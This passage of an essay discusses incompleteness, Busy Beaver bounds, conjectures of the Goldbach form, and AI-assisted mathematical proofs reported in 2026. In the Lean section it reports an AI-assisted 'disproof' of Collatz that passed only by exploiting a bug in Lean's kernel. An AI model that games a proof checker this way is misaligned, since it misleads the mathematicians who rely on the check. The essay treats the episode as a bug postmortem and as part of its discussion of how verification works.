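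If set theory is consistent, there is some n for which it can't prove the value of BB(n). As explained above, a consistent system can't prove that a program searching its theorems for 0 = 1 will never stop. Suppose a machine with n states carries out this search for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF proved the value of BB(n), it could also prove, by calculation, that the machine is still running after that many steps and so never stops. So ZF, if it is consistent, can't prove the value of BB(n). Adding the axiom of choice doesn't help, because if ZFC proves that a machine runs for ever, ZF proves it too.

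People have competed to build such machines with as few states as possible. These are some of the records BusyBeaverWiki lists:

| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
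| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The first Busy Beaver value that can't be proved in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is somewhere between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it is BB(20) or earlier. Even at that size, ZFC only has to be unable to decide whether some of the machines halt, and most may be easy to analyse.

### Conjectures that a finite check could refute

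Blanchard and colleagues also mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes.

Such a machine exists because the conjecture says that every whole number n passes a certain test, and a program can carry out the test for any n. If a conjecture of this form is false, some number fails the test, and ZFC can prove that it does by direct calculation. So if ZFC can't refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would therefore also prove the conjecture. That proof would have to use some assumption that ZFC can't prove, such as the consistency of ZFC.

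The Riemann hypothesis has the same form, although this is harder to see. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeros of a function on the complex numbers. Aaronson cites a result by Jeffrey Lagarias, who showed that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every positive whole number n, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the formula gives about 28.32. A single number that broke this rule would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis.

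The twin prime conjecture is different. It states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If it were false, there would be a last pair, but no finite calculation would show that it was the last. So a proof that the conjecture is independent would not automatically show whether it is true.

### P versus NP

P ≠ NP also lacks the Goldbach form. It is equivalent to a claim about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The claim is that for every program and every time limit that is a fixed power of the formula's length, there is a formula on which the program fails to give the right answer in time. If P ≠ NP is false, some program gives the right answer within such a limit on every formula, but checking finitely many formulas can't establish that.

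Aaronson points out, however, that some statements of the Goldbach form come very close to P ≠ NP. A circuit is a network of simple logical components built for inputs of one length. Let A be the statement that circuits for satisfiability need more than about n^(log n) components for formulas of length n. For each n, a program could in principle try every smaller circuit, so A has the Goldbach form. A also implies P ≠ NP, and most experts would expect A to be true if P ≠ NP is.

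Apart from Gödel's own method, the methods logicians had for proving a statement independent of Peano Arithmetic showed that it remains unprovable even if every true statement of the Goldbach form is added to the axioms. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is unprovable in this stronger sense. If someone showed the same for P ≠ NP, A would have to be false, because otherwise it would be among the added axioms and P ≠ NP would follow from it. Circuits only slightly larger than a fixed power of n would then be enough to solve satisfiability. So a proof of independence by these methods would also show that problems now considered intractable are almost easy, at least for circuits designed separately for each input length.

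Logicians have shown that some much weaker systems can't prove certain statements close to P ≠ NP. Alexander Razborov did so for a fragment of arithmetic, assuming that certain codes are hard to break. But a closely related fragment can't even carry out the simple counting argument that most functions need enormous circuits, so we may learn little from such results about how hard P ≠ NP is to prove in ZFC. In an email discussion, the logician Harvey Friedman noted that nobody yet knew how to show that P = NP is independent even of systems much weaker than Peano Arithmetic (*Aaronson's Summary of Incompleteness*, 2017).

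The difficulty also has an explanation unrelated to independence. In the 1990s Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that many natural ways to prove that a problem needs large circuits would also yield a method for breaking codes. If those codes are secure, as most experts believe, such proofs can't exist, though other kinds of proof still could.

The survey concludes that P ≠ NP is either true or false, but that people may be unable to prove which. In a later blog post, *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, Aaronson accepts that P ≠ NP might be independent of ZF but considers this "rather unlikely".

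### Chaitin's and Conway's predictions

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin argued for decades that his colleagues took incompleteness too lightly. Chaitin (2003), in *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis*, proposed the Riemann hypothesis and P ≠ NP as the two best candidates for new axioms. He thought mathematicians could accept conjectures that had passed many numerical tests and had many useful consequences, just as physicists accept principles that agree with experiments and explain a great deal. He recognized that nobody could first prove that the Riemann hypothesis needed to be an axiom, because proving it independent would prove it true, so adopting it would have to be "a matter of faith".

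Numerical tests can mislead. Gauss's formula for estimating the number of primes below a given number gave too high a figure in every case anyone checked. J. E. Littlewood proved that it must sometimes give too low a figure, though he couldn't name a case. Chaitin mentioned this example but didn't think it undermined his proposal.

The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to need a new axiom. Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. (Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but nobody added anything to it for this proof.) Chaitin had not ruled out such a proof, and even suggested a way to look for one. His other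 candidate for a new axiom, P ≠ NP, is still open.

John Conway, the inventor of the Game of Life, expected to find unprovable statements among much simpler problems. His examples resemble the Collatz problem, in which you start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd, and then repeat with the result. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and eventually 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1. Scientific American repeats a story that during the cold war everybody at Yale worked on it for about a month without result.

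Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, describes a game similar to the Collatz problem. It uses a list of 24 fractions, and each move multiplies the current number by the first fraction that gives a whole number. The starting number can encode any program, including one that searches for a contradiction in a given set of axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the search never finds one and the game never reaches 1, but the axioms can't prove this. As with Hilbert's tenth problem, this result concerns a number chosen to encode a difficult question, and doesn't apply to the Collatz problem itself.

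Conway's simplest example of a statement that he believed to be true but unprovable involves a different rule. Multiply an even number by 3/2. Multiply an odd number by 3/4 and round to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, this gives

8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, …

The numbers in the sequence double about every twelve steps on average, and after 200,000 steps they exceed 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Conway was sure that the sequence never returns to 8, and called this "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious. But a return always has some tiny chance, and he saw no reason that would rule it out, so he warned readers not to expect a proof. His claim has the Goldbach form, because if the sequence did return to 8, a finite calculation would show it. A proof that the claim is independent would therefore prove the claim.

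Conway at first gave the Collatz conjecture only a slight chance of being unprovable, but a similar argument about large cycles persuaded him that this was very likely. The argument is weak because a probability estimate treats numbers as if they had no relevant structure, and a proof may depend on structure nobody has noticed yet. Treating powers of whole numbers as random would also have implied a tiny chance of a very large counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, at least for exponents above 3. Conway recalls that some people had speculated that this theorem was unprovable too, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

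The full Collatz conjecture is still open. In September 2026, Lech Mazur published a Lean-checked proof that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. It appeared on ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics. This is progress on the typical case, but a single exception would refute the conjecture, so Conway could still be right about Collatz.

### Counting the known cases

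Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of open questions, and volunteers keep a database of them. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives these totals for 17 October 2026:

| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved, disproved or otherwise solved | 576 |
| Independent of ZFC | 3 |
| Not provable in ZFC, but perhaps refutable | 3 |
| Not refutable in ZFC, but perhaps provable | 6 |
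| Open, with a finite calculation that could settle them at least one way | 40 |
| Completely open | 593 |
| All | 1,221 |

Mathematicians have solved nearly 200 problems for every one that turned out to be independent. Even counting the nine half-settled cases, independence has come up in only about 1% of the problems. Erdős often worked on infinite sets, where independence is most common, so it is probably rarer among his questions about whole numbers.

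The categories are not exact. In the online discussion *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026), the database's founder, Thomas Bloom, says the labels are summaries and sometimes somewhat arbitrary. Eight of the 40 problems in the table's second-to-last category are labelled "decidable", meaning that only a finite calculation remains. As Huschenbeth notes, such a problem can't be independent, although the calculation may be far too long for anyone to carry out.

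These figures cover questions that mathematicians chose because they looked answerable, so they don't give the share of all mathematical questions that are independent. Erdős, for example, offered cash prizes for many of his questions because he hoped someone would solve them. A random arithmetic statement a million symbols long might be much less likely to have a proof. But other questions that mathematicians chose are the better comparison for judging whether a famous conjecture is independent.

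The count may also miss cases among the open problems. Anyone who showed that a conjecture of the Goldbach form is independent of ZFC would also prove the conjecture from stronger assumptions. Until someone does, an independent conjecture of this form will look the same as one that is merely unsolved.

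## What AI's mathematical results of 2026 show about the arguments

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was one of several proofs that autumn in which AI settled questions open for decades. In 1949 Max Newman thought that only experiment could show whether a machine can do original mathematics, and these proofs are the best experiments so far.

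### A proof in 17 million lines

The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose positions determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½.

According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, the proof has one hard step and two easier ones. The hard step shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below roughly √x throughout some stretches very far along the number line. The second step shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would make the sums break that bound, so there is no such zero. In the last step, the zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is ½, so there are none to the left of it either.

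Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper. The communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the code the next day, relying on four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The questions are whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the intended statement, and whether it exploits an error in Lean. To illustrate the first, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's whole numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.

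In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the code exploited a programming error in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step. An out-of-date version of a second checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated error. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, then had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker never accepts a contradiction. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit such an error unless someone asked it to.

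According to Sutherland, Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and an independently written checker took about 28 minutes. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted this shorter version.

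### Fluids, 4,000 problems and a speed limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result among theorems with complete formal proofs. On 20 November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force, according to a post that month on Terence Tao's blog. That proof also has a version that a computer can check.

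In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. So the model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

Buzzard's post shows why each of these results needs its own check. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the others because of a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. In one paper, for example, OpenAI claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

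One result from November is itself a proof of impossibility. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices, by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Since the 1960s mathematicians have found methods with smaller and smaller exponents, and many expected that the exponent could get as close to 2 as one likes. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the 111-page paper in which OpenAI presents a proof by its model that the best possible exponent is 9/4. A computer has checked part of the proof. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the three exponents give

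10¹² (schoolbook), 10⁹ (OpenAI's result), 10⁸ (what many had hoped for)

OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the November paper added a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent. Like Wantzel's theorem about trisecting angles, the proof covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. It shows that AI can discover mathematical limits, even though AI is also subject to them.

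### Lean has Gödel sentences too

AI solved these problems in Lean, a formal system that contains arithmetic. Because it contains arithmetic, Lean can't prove some true statements of arithmetic if it is consistent, including the statement that it is consistent.

Lean's axioms are stronger than ZFC. They are as strong as ZFC with added axioms that supply infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large for the operations of ZFC to reach from below. The sets one can build below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so if one such cardinal exists, ZFC is consistent. Lean can therefore prove the consistency of ZFC, and with it ZFC's Gödel sentence. *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019) used Lean to check one of ZFC's best-known limits, that it can't prove the continuum hypothesis.

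Lean can't do the same for itself, and its developers have met this limit in practice. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains that the proof about con-leche assumes the consistency of a set theory. The developers could not simply remove that assumption, because if a checker handles all of Lean's logic, a proof in Lean that the checker never accepts a contradiction would amount to a proof in Lean that Lean is consistent.

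One can believe the Riemann hypothesis on this evidence without believing in inaccessible cardinals. The hypothesis has the Goldbach form, so if it were false, a finite calculation in Lean could refute it, and Lean's axioms would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation. So if those axioms are consistent, the hypothesis is true.

The twin prime conjecture does not have the Goldbach form, and a consistent system can prove false statements of other forms, as the "self-hating" systems do. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) use this conjecture to ask how far someone who accepts the stronger set theory can trust a Lean proof. They show that Lean and that set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, so such a person could trust a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture as well.

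The checks don't establish that ZFC alone proves the Riemann hypothesis, but it would be very surprising if a theorem about prime numbers needed inaccessible cardinals.

### What the results refute

Machines have now found deep new proofs, which some people claimed they never could. That claim never followed from Gödel's theorem, and Lucas did not make it, since his argument needed only one difference between minds and machines. But Penrose expected sufficiently probing questions to reveal a computer's lack of understanding, and Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on material absent from their training. Training data does not contain the proof of an open conjecture, even if it contains many of the ideas the proof uses.

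In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He is answering the suspicion that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it, which was reasonable for some earlier successes. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters had predicted one around 2035. Claude itself, when asked, gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day period.

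Another claim is that for every consistent machine there is some truth it can't prove. This is a theorem, so no list of successes could count against it, and it applies to Lean now just as it did before November 2026. But the theorem doesn't show that people can prove the truths a machine can't. As far as anyone knows, people can't establish the statements Lean can't prove without adopting new axioms, which a machine can also do.

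After the 2026 results, anti-mechanists can no longer point to great theorems, their most natural example, as the kind of thing only a mind could find. But the results don't prove mechanism, because a finite list of theorems can't show that a machine could prove everything people could ever prove.

### The problems that AI did not solve

OpenAI's model produced nothing worth publishing on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. These failures are very weak evidence that many of those problems have no proof.

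Suppose that 1% of such problems are independent of the usual axioms, which is about the share in the Erdős database, and that the model solves 9% of the others. Of every 1,000 problems, 10 are then independent, and the model fails on about 901 of the remaining 990. Among its failures, the independent problems make up

10 / (10 + 901) ≈ 1.1%

So a failure raises the probability of independence from 1% to 1.1%. Even a failure by a model that solved 90% of the provable problems would raise it only to about 9%. The October runs were also short, averaging about three hours per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

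In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, though it improved a related result while trying. Anyone who had taken that failure as a sign that the hypothesis was unprovable would have been shown wrong within months.

Longer searches don't remove the difficulty. Suppose a program could take any statement and compute a length L such that, if the statement has a proof in Lean, it has one shorter than L. Checking every text shorter than L would then show whether the statement is provable. But it follows from Turing's work that no program can determine this for every statement, so no program can compute such a length. There is therefore no general rule for when to give up a search. Showing that a statement is unprovable requires a proof that it is, such as Cohen's for the continuum hypothesis.

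### How much people contributed

The amount of human guidance varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who compared Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt each. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that each prompt usually went to a single AI agent.

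In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge takes credit for the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and for finding the right situation in which to try it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof repeats one construction in a chain, and in his favourite example, Claude suggested making the chain about √X links long for a sum over the numbers up to X. One of the proof's starting points came from OpenAI's October release, so the proof drew on the work of two companies' models.

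Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is harder to divide. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related problems, building on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster posted about this work, and about his dealings with OpenAI, hours before OpenAI's announcement (Computational Complexity, 2026). He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it.

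So the Riemann proof is not evidence that an AI working alone could have found it in November. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, though people still chose the problems.

An anti-mechanist could say that human insight steered the search and that no program has this insight. But whatever Alpöge contributed, the finished proof is a list of steps in a formal system, so a program that tried every possible text in order of length would eventually reach it. Nobody could find it that way in practice, because even at ten characters a line, with 50 possible characters, there are more than 10^1,000,000 texts as long as the 76,000-line version. The insight was needed to make the search short enough, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on how well a program can do that. The single-prompt results suggest that programs can now do much of this themselves.

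### Proof without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. For most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which people could share, build on and check for themselves. A proof therefore gave what the two philosophers call non-testimonial reasons for belief, so in principle nobody had to take anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs are better at excluding these, but a formal proof can exclude them without being intelligible to anyone.

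Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He won't say that he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

This is partly right, but the contrast with earlier mathematics is not so sharp. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, whereas most people can't check a long proof in a field they don't know. Whoever reruns it still has to trust the checker and the hardware, but mathematicians also trust their colleagues for results outside their own fields, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

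The complaint about intelligibility is stronger. Alpöge first said the written argument was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true figure as 60,000. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but its version of the argument relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter account that appeared on 2 December, does not derive the crucial arithmetical bound. So two weeks after the release, nobody had written a complete proof that people could read.

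Someone who shares Penrose's view could take the objection further and argue that understanding requires consciousness and that Claude is not conscious. On this view, Claude produced a correct proof much as a chess engine produces a good move, through a search guided by a checker. Any understanding came from Alpöge, and when Claude went beyond him, nobody understood the result.

A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is defined by what it does, would say that understanding a proof consists of being able to answer questions about it, find its unnecessary parts, explain it and adapt it to new problems. Claude helped to find unnecessary parts when it cut 17 million lines to 76,000. On this view, a system that can do all of these things understands the proof, and anything it still lacks makes no difference to the work.

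The functionalist has the stronger argument about ability. If understanding has effects, as Penrose believes, those effects can be tested, and finding the proof was a very demanding test. If it has none, lacking it can't keep a machine below the human level. But by the functionalist's own standard, the systems of November 2026 had not shown everything that understanding involves. Explaining a proof so that other people can use its ideas is a large part of a mathematician's job, and that part was unfinished, though no theorem prevents machines from completing it.

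### A chess position from 2017

Penrose's supporters have offered a much simpler test of understanding. In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position that it expected people to handle better than computers. White, who moves first, has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. Chess engines of the time counted the pieces and scored the position as winning for Black, but White can easily draw.

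Black can move only its bishops, because its own pieces and White's pawns block everything else. All three bishops are on dark squares and can move only to other dark squares, so they can't capture White's pawns, which are all on light squares. If White moves only the king, and only diagonally, the king stays on light squares and no bishop can attack it. White must not take a rook, because that would let Black's other pieces out. After fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

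An engine can score this position wrongly and still play it well. Its search can find that taking a rook loses the game, so it moves the king, which doesn't lose. Its score also falls to zero once its search reaches the fifty-move limit.

The draw is also easy to confirm by brute force. While White keeps to the plan, only the king and the three bishops move, so there are fewer than 320,000 possible arrangements, counting whose turn it is. A short program could check them all in seconds, and a language model that can run code could write that program. The model could also repeat the argument about colours, but a right answer from a current model would prove little because that argument has been on the internet since 2017.

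Chess engines usually judge a game by counting material and searching a limited number of moves ahead, and the position does expose a weakness in that method. People notice that the position is blocked and stop counting. But their reasoning fits in one paragraph, and a program can carry it out. Chess also has only finitely many positions, so nothing about it is uncomputable.
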